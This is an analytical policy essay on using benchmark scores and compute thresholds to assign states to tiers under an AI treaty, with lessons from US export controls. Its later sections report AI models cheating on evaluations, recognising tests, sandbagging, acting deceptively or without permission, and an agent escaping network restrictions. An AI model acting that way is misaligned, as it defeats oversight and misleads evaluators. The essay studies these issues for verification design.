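| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | France | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |

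Under a treaty with this threshold, the United States and China would be in the stricter tier, and France would fall 0.05 short of the threshold. A gain of about two percentage points on the mathematics test would have moved France into the stricter tier.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method's stability by adding random errors to every score. They used typical errors of 2.5 percentage points, which they consider larger than ordinary differences in test set-up would produce. The ranking of the 33 models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.97), and they concluded that the method is robust enough for practical use. But errors of that size would typically shift a combined score by 0.13, so Mistral Large would cross the threshold in about one test out of three. Chance could therefore decide the tier of a state near the threshold, even when the overall ranking is stable.

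The four benchmarks turned out to have nearly equal weight, between 23 and 26 per cent each, so Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simple average as an alternative. GPT-4o averages 63.8 per cent and Mistral Large 63.5 per cent, so France would again fall just short. Its diplomats could check the calculation themselves.

Testing could stop early for weak models to save money. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. A model that passes that cut-off but then scores below 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and below 45 per cent on MATH-level-5 would also need no more. These cut-offs are illustrative. In the annex data, the MMLU-Pro cut-off alone would have removed 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 reached GPT-4o's combined score.

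It would also have removed DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues class as near the frontier in 2025. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and it finished 31st. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this fault and present the exercise as a proof of concept. If a treaty had used this test and R1 had been its home state's best model, the token limit could have kept that state in the lighter tier.

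### A common scale for models and tests

The JRC method works best when every model is tested on every benchmark, which is rare outside a regulator's own programme. A plain average can mislead badly when models are given different tests. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products, some tested mostly on easy attacks and others mostly on hard ones. Averaging moved the third-best product to first place. Item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each candidate, recovered the true order. However, the comparison favoured item response theory because Kang generated the data with the same kind of statistical model that it assumes.

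Epoch AI uses a similar approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 2, models one, two and three units above the difficulty score 88, 98 and 99.8 per cent. The same improvement in ability therefore produces smaller gains as scores approach 100 per cent.

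A computer program searches for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They could still compare two models that had never been tested on the same benchmark, because other models had been tested on benchmarks used for each.

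The published index has an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the US company Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

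A legal threshold on this scale would need wide margins. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 155, nobody could be confident whether the model was above it.

A model's score can also change after it is first calculated. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data together, so a new result for one model can slightly shift the scores of others. In 2026 it also adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that results now depend on the treatment of perfect scores. In the equation, a score of exactly 100 per cent would require infinite ability, so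 the statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower one. Treaty drafters could freeze one version of the index, but they would then have to negotiate every correction.

METR, a US research organisation, offers a capability measure with a more familiar unit. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

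horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

On their original scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives horizons of about four minutes and three hours. Negotiators would probably find it easier to agree on "a task that takes an expert a full working day" than on 155 index points. But in May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. An eight-hour threshold would still be workable, but a forty-hour threshold would require longer tests.

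### How quickly a threshold ages

GPT-4o was out of date as a reference model before the JRC published the proposal in October 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose it in February 2025, and by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. GPT-4o scores below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 on the Epoch index, at least 44 points behind the current record. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about three years of progress at that rate.

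Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that regulators review the benchmarks, the threshold and the test protocol every six months. Their table has no score for o1, but o1-preview scored 2.79. If a review had set the threshold at that score, only o1-preview and OpenAI's o3-mini would have reached it. China's best valid result was DeepSeek-V3's 1.83, so China would have left the stricter tier without losing any capability. A regulator can make such changes for companies by publishing new guidelines, but treaty members would have to accept them twice a year, knowing in advance which states would change tier.

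Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks in their example, was already saturated by May 2025.

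FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, went from launch to saturation in about fourteen months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved around 5 per cent of the problems. A few months later, Ho and colleagues still estimated that its difficulty was far above the ability of existing models, though they warned that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks because so few models do well on them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

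The JRC proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues counts a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. A regulator could therefore keep using a test with 43 problems until all three models had perfect scores, because a single mistake lowers a score by 2.3 points. The regulator could lower the assumed maximum to allow for faulty questions, but would first have to identify them.

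New tests take time and money to build, so researchers have looked for ways to get more information from old ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether the way a model solves an easy problem predicts how well it would do on a hard one. The researchers had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts in which two models had solved a task correctly, then used the results to predict the models' ability on harder problems. Across 16 models, this reduced the prediction error by a factor of 5.3 compared with using the saturated benchmark scores alone.

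The method failed when AI developers changed their approach. In early 2025, judges calibrated on older models badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The average squared error was 6.2 for those models and 0.24 for the others released at the time. Hiding the reasoning also made predictions worse in coding, cybersecurity and science, and companies often keep the reasoning private. A treaty secretariat could use the method in the months before a new benchmark was ready, but the method might miss a sudden jump in capability, when an accurate measurement would matter most.

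Another way to avoid saturated tests is to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers do this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the idea but points out that results depend on the data used and how each developer divides text into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models are almost three years apart. A state whose laboratory made all of that progress would barely have moved on this indicator.

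### A fixed model or a distance from the frontier

The JRC reviews would keep raising the threshold, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A treaty could instead keep the same reference model permanently. Suppose one version of the treaty sets an absolute threshold of 150 on the Epoch index, the level of GPT-5. Another sets a relative threshold 14 points below the record, or about one year behind, since the record rises by 14 points a year. Norland's best model scores 162 and its laboratory then closes, while Sudland's best model starts at 148 and improves as fast as the record.

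| November | Record | Relative threshold | Norland's best | Sudland's best | Stricter tier at 150 | Stricter tier under the relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 174 | 160 | 162 | 148 | Norland | Norland |
| 2027 | 188 | 174 | 162 | 162 | Both | Neither |
| 2028 | 202 | 188 | 162 | 176 | Both | Neither |

By 2028, Sudland has a model more capable than any that existed in 2026, yet the relative threshold leaves it in the lighter tier. If a score of 174 is dangerous today, this is a serious false negative. The absolute threshold reclassifies Sudland, but it would eventually reclassify most states with a competent laboratory, and inspectors would have to spread their time across all of them.

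An absolute threshold is also hard to apply when benchmarks change. Setting the score that counts as "as capable as GPT-5" on a new test requires running GPT-5 on it, and the model's developer may have withdrawn it by then. The secretariat would need to either keep a working copy of the reference model or link old and new tests statistically, as Epoch AI does.

### Whether a general score follows danger

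All these measures are based on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, accepts that general capability correlates strongly with the potential for harm, but argues that measuring it is a poor substitute for testing for the harm itself. A model somewhat behind the frontier can still help with a cyberattack, and a general reasoning test may not reveal whether a model can supply dangerous biological information.

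Even within ordinary benchmarks, a single overall score hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index, but Lee reports that Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering. If the two models belonged to different states, the choice of index would decide which state ranked first. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model can be very good in its own field but get a low general score. It publishes a separate cybersecurity index, which includes many tests that the general index leaves out.

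Claude Fable 5.2 shows that a model can achieve a record score and still test negative for a particular danger. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic concluded Mythos 5.2 did not cross the second of the company's biology thresholds. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model to produce research reports, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was still clearly useful. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

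A test by Epoch AI suggests the opposite. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 was not among the three leading models that Lee lists, so a threshold meant to catch only the leaders could have missed it.

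Tests of specific dangers are harder to turn into law because they are less developed. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature, with benchmarks for spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person) and for attacks a model carries out on its own. Researchers are still working on tests for biological and chemical weapons, and tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He counts METR's time horizon as a loss-of-control test because a system that can work alone for longer may be harder to oversee. He would reserve the expensive tests for models that score high enough on a general capability screen, plus any model intended for a sensitive use such as running critical infrastructure.

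It is also unclear what score on such a test should count as dangerous. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology but complains that the company has not made clear what higher result would have crossed the threshold. A company can use its judgement after seeing the results, but a treaty would need to set the score beforehand, because a government facing inspections would dispute any figure chosen after its model was tested.

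Danger-specific tests would also require inspectors to examine more models. Under a general index, they need only the highest score in each state. But the model most useful for an attack may be a smaller one trained for that purpose, so a state's best general model could score below the threshold on a cyberattack test while another model in the same country scored above it.

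## Whether a state's benchmark results can be trusted

To find a state's highest score, inspectors must test its strongest model, which laboratories often do not release. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes continued tasks without asking permission. It was also better at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, until 17 November. A secretariat that tested only public models would have judged OpenAI by the older GPT-6 Astra for at least seven weeks.

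OpenAI had at least one other unreleased model at the time. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which OpenAI published on 8 September, contains a proof produced by an internal system. The proof concerns a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. In October, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI gave no release date for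 the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Published output is a poor substitute for access to the model. Many of the proofs OpenAI posted are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether a proof is correct, but this check can't show how much help the model had in finding the proof. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

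If a state's best public score is genuine, it is a lower bound on what the state's models can do. A high score can therefore justify moving the state up a tier, but a state with a low score may still have models too capable for the lighter tier.

Commercial laboratories have reasons to publicise an unreleased model, as OpenAI did with its mathematics results, but a military programme has no customers to impress. If Estmark's army trains a model to break into foreign networks, Estmark's public score might still come from a mediocre chatbot. Inspectors who learned of the programme could ask to test the model, but Estmark would probably object that the results would reveal which systems it can attack. It might offer to run the test itself and report the score, but inspectors would then have to trust the state's word again. A benchmark trigger is probably close to useless for secret programmes,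 and inspectors would have to look for chips, electricity use and people willing to talk.

### One model, several scores

Even with full access, the result depends on how inspectors run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

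Under a treaty with a threshold of 80 per cent, the choice of harness would decide the tier of GPT-6 Astra's home state. The model scored 99.9 per cent with one harness. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent at its maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting. The inspectors couldn't defend the lower score as the more affordable one to obtain, because that run cost about $26,000 and the higher-scoring run about $19,000. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the state's tier under the standard harness would depend on the reasoning effort, because the model scored only 38.6 per cent at medium effort.

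OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with that harness and 38.3 per cent with its reasoning retained and its history condensed. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings developers use in their products. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a common harness is the only fair way to compare companies, and it now publishes both results with labels. For a treaty concerned with danger, OpenAI has the better argument, because an attacker would use whatever settings worked best.

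Mixing the two conditions is worse than using either one consistently. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the first score was obtained with OpenAI's features and the second with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this mistake in its own coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent.

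Scoring rules can affect benchmark results even more than agent software does. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods, in one case extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The table applies a hypothetical 24-hour threshold to METR's three estimates.

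| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Tier of the model's home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lighter |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Stricter |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – | Stricter |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring whether a model can do long software projects properly. But the ability to hack a test is itself worrying. It would make little sense for a treaty concerned with cyberattacks and loss of control to move a state to the lighter tier because its model hacked the test and received a lower score.

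METR considers none of the three figures robust. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few disputed attempts can change the result a great deal. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. An expert can reasonably make that judgement, but a government facing inspections would ask why its tier depended on it.

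### Who wants a low score, and who wants a high one

A state gains from a low score if it wants to avoid inspections, but may prefer a high one if it wants prestige, investors or a say in the treaty's decisions. If the stricter tier came with a seat on the governing council, some governments might gladly accept its duties.

For now, most of the pressure is to score high. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch text for the model, OpenAI claims that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Hobbhahn and colleagues expect this commercial pressure to discourage deliberately low scores, since customers would take them as a sign of a poor product.

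This deterrent has a gap. A developer in OpenAI's position could give customers the 99.9 per cent figure and the treaty secretariat the 62.7 per cent figure, and both would be true. Drafters could close the gap by counting the highest score a developer has published anywhere, but that would not help with a state laboratory that sells nothing.

The early stopping that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose can also make a low score easier to fake. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed to score only a little over 11 points lower on MMLU-Pro to end its test at the first step, but about 26 points lower on the hard science questions to fall below the overall threshold through those questions alone. Stopping early saves money only when inspectors have no reason to doubt the first result.

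### Hidden abilities and memorised answers

A developer can deliberately make a model underperform by training it to do badly, or by testing it in a way that doesn't bring out its ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss both as tactics an adversarial company might try, and cite no case of either. They think inadequate testing is unlikely in question-and-answer tests, where the regulator fixes the procedure in detail, and easier in tests of agents. The ARC-AGI-3 results support the point about agents, since two defensible set-ups gave scores 37 points apart without any bad faith.

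A model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case the state may be as wrong as the inspectors about what its model can do. METR, which could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. This is evidence that the model could recognise a test, but not that it deliberately underperformed, and it also cheated, which would have raised its score. METR is more worried about later models. If they misbehave much less, they may have improved or learned to avoid detection, and METR says a normal test before release cannot distinguish the two.

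A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can score higher by repeating them, so a state could move up a tier for an ability it doesn't have. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test in which a model must find a security flaw in code. If the flaw was in its training data, the model may reproduce a known attack from memory, and the test no longer measures whether it can discover new flaws. Even if the flaw wasn't in the training data, the model might be able to look it up online during the test. Cutting off internet access would prevent this but make the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

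Contamination, the leak of test material into training, is hard to prove from scores alone. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, well above its official score of 7.8 per cent. The model might have learned something about the public games in training, or those games may be easier.

### What inspectors could do

A treaty could ban training on test questions, whether to raise scores or to lower them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest enforcing such a ban through statistical analysis and reports from employees, and also suggest hidden test sets, which can reveal both kinds of manipulation. If Norland's model does much better on public questions than on hidden ones of equal difficulty, its developer may have trained it on the public set, while a much worse result on the public questions may mean the developer trained it to fail them.

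If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can see every test question. To keep the questions secret, inspectors would have to run the model on machines they control or replace the questions after each use. A government that moved up a tier because of a secret test would also want to see what was in it. The secretariat could publish the scoring method and threshold before the test and the questions afterwards, but it would then need a new set of questions each time.

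The inspectors could also run every test themselves. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests what access they would need. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw reasoning and a guide to its own agent software. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information and that nobody should treat the exercise as formal oversight. Treaty inspectors would need the right to report a score without the developer's consent.

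Independent tests are useful because they can contradict the developer's. In its own test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Mint reports that in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's suppliers. The institute's test would rank the two models in the opposite order from OpenAI's, although both results may be correct, since the tests were different and measured behaviour more than ability.

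Hobbhahn and colleagues would let a regulator's score prevail if it is substantially better than the developer's and was obtained with the same methods. Requiring the same methods weakens this rule, because an inspector who repeated GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard harness would get about 62.7 per cent again and miss the 99.9 per cent score. A treaty should let inspectors choose their own methods and count the best result, though they may still need the developer's advice to find the best settings.

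Inspectors could use fine-tuning to look for abilities that a model doesn't show. They would train it a little further on tasks like those in the test and measure how far its score rose. But the extra training can also teach the model something new. A little fine-tuning greatly improved the maths score of the small model that Erben and colleagues describe, although nobody had suggested that it was hiding abilities. Drafters could avoid the question of intent by defining a model's capability as its score after a fixed amount of further training, which is roughly what a thief with a copy of the model could achieve. However, inspectors would need to alter a copy of the model, which many developers would consider more intrusive than the test itself.

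Inspectors who have verified a model's declared training compute could also compare it with the model's score. A score far below what that much compute normally yields would justify a second test, although the cause may be innocent, such as the token limit that lowered DeepSeek-R1's score in the JRC exercise.

The transcripts may also offer clues, since a model that handled the easy tasks expertly and then failed the hard ones would look suspicious. But the judging method in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* has not been tested on models that hide their ability. In four of ten past periods in maths and science, it also did no better than assigning every new model the average ability of earlier ones.

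### Results arrive late

A benchmark score can rise only after a model has the ability being tested. If inspectors test models when companies release them, the delay between the ability and the score includes the time the model spends in the laboratory before release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company found a disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture, which it published in May 2026, while evaluating an unreleased model. Inspectors waiting for a release could not have scored that model at the time.

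The lag can continue after the test. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but OpenAI did not announce until 29 July that two settings nearly tripled the model's score on the public puzzle games. A state could cross a threshold when somebody finds a better way to run a model the state has had for months. Its tier would change then, and the treaty would have to specify whether the state had breached its duties before the discovery.

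Inspectors could shorten the delay by testing saved copies of a model during training, say once a month. They would still be up to a month behind, plus the time the tests take, and they would need to know that the training run existed.

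## How hardware and algorithmic progress move a fixed compute threshold

Inspectors can count chips and operations before a model exists, so a compute threshold avoids the delay of benchmark scores. But the number in the treaty stays the same while chips get faster and training methods improve. The United States struggled with part of this problem for ten years in its export rules for computers.

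### The speed limits of 1996 to 2006

From January 1996, US export rules sorted countries into four tiers. Officials based a country's tier on its record on non-proliferation agreements, its relations with the United States and the risk that it would pass computers on, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any American computer without a licence. States that Washington accused of supporting terrorism were in Tier 4 and could expect a refusal. Tier 2 (including much of South America and South-East Asia) and Tier 3 (including China, Russia, India and Pakistan) each had a speed limit above which a computer needed a licence. The limits were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

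| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (Tier 2 merged into Tier 1) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | – | 190,000 |

The Tier 3 limit rose 27-fold in about six years. Without these increases, the rules would soon have covered office computers. By 2004, most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so some would have needed an export licence for Chile as well as for China.

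Officials justified most of the increases by pointing to the computers buyers could already get. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) describes computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS as so widely available that they had become "uncontrollable". The bureau also said it expected to raise the new Tier 2 limit again within six months. The following year, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) called 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable" level for Tier 3 and dropped the lower limit for military buyers there. The lower limit was based on the assumption that four-processor machines were easier to obtain and assemble than eight-processor ones, which was no longer true.

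The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gives clustering as a reason for the increase to 85,000 MTOPS, since buyers could reach high speeds by linking many personal computers. A congressional committee had already reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this with slower machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite reports that Intel's new Itanium chip prompted the 2002 increase. A popular server with 32 of these chips ran at 190,000 MTOPS, which was exactly the new limit.

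Critics objected that the limits followed the market and no longer had any connection with danger. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials had not worked out which military uses they wanted to prevent at each speed. No law defined "widely available" or "controllable" either. According to a popular anecdote, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS computer. Every limit in the table was at least seven times as high. A commission convened by CSIS wanted to abolish the controls, arguing that no single parameter measured a computer's performance adequately. Defenders replied that an imperfect common measure was better than none.

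The law also made the limits slow to change. In 1999, the president had to report to Congress and wait about 180 days before raising the computer speed that triggered advance notice of a Tier 3 sale. Congress later cut this wait to 60 days. Moving a country out of Tier 3 took 120 days. A treaty amendment that needed ratification would take much longer.

In 2006, the government replaced the unit as well as the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that MTOPS included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had learned to perform in bulk, and therefore overstated scientific performance by as much as a factor of two. It also put clusters of ordinary processors on a level with vector supercomputers, specialised machines that the government considered more important for national security. The new formula counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and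 weights them by the type of machine:

adjusted peak performance = weight × operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, while an ordinary cluster needed one only above 2.5 trillion. BIS chose this level partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. It also admitted that officials had repeatedly overlooked a 500 MTOPS figure elsewhere in the regulations during earlier revisions.

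### Crossing the threshold and staying below it

If a treaty set each state's tier by its stock of compute, progress in hardware would move states into higher tiers. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents and Sudland has 10,000. If Sudland's stock grows as fast as the world's, by a factor of 3.3 a year, it will cross the threshold in just under two years, though its share of the world's stock will not have changed. The compute used in training runs is growing even faster, by about five times a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Erben and colleagues attribute the growth since 2018 to faster chips, longer runs and the use of more chips, and find that the number of chips has recently mattered most.

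Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a state build a more capable model while staying below the threshold. Researchers describe this with the concept of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows each year:

effective compute = physical compute × gᵗ

Here g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and t is the number of years since a reference date. If g is 3 and the reference date is 2026, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁶. It should produce a model about as capable as one from a 2026 run nine times its size. The 2028 run would not count under a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

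Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year on their capability scale. A developer that always trained just under a fixed threshold could therefore gain 1.05 units, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in about three and a half years. This figure is very uncertain, since their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year implies anywhere from about two to ten years.

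### How fast methods improve

The most cited estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and others in 2024, is that the compute needed to get the same result from a language model falls by a factor of about three each year. They based this on how well 231 models of different dates and sizes predict text. Newer models have usually been larger too, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute.

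*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reaches a somewhat lower figure by combining the contributions of particular innovations. It finds a gain of about 3,360 times over ten years (about 2.3 times a year), while the 2024 estimate implies 22,000 times (about 2.7 times a year). The newer total includes a factor of 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 from improvements that help equally at every scale. Most or all of the remaining factor of about 350 comes from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use.

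These results cast doubt on a constant yearly rate of progress. Most of the progress came from one design change, so several years of little improvement could be followed by a large jump. The gain also depends on the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, methods may have improved by a factor of only 20 over the decade, less than the paper's factor of 32 for hardware.

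In 2025, Ho and colleagues produced a higher estimate, using benchmark results instead of text prediction. They assume that a model's capability depends on its training compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at families of models that the same developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. They then calculated b for the leading models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the yearly rise by the slope gives the efficiency gain:

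g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. If additional compute helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the progress. The first two Llama families give gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less but had no strong reason to leave it out, so their full range runs from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that methods are not improving at all. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, they got a ninefold gain a year.

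The highest estimates are for catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so their figure leaves out part of this effect. The catch-up rate is more relevant to a treaty that aims to keep a known danger from spreading, but it is also the least settled.

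If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the time until it takes 10²⁴ is ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years:

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Text prediction, 2024 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Benchmarks, leading models | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 9 times | Benchmarks, best methods | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 16 times | Catch-up, low estimate | 0.8 | 1.7 |
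| 60 times | Catch-up, high estimate | 0.6 | 1.1 |

More research may not narrow the range soon. Erben and colleagues point out that testing efficiency at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive, and suggest that regulators pay for experiments that remove one improvement at a time. The rate of algorithmic progress could also change. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run without waiting for new factories, and that AI may take over this kind of research relatively early, which would speed it up further.

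### A month on 1,000 chips

A hundredfold fall in the compute required makes a dangerous run much easier to hide. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s can complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days:

1,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.53 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

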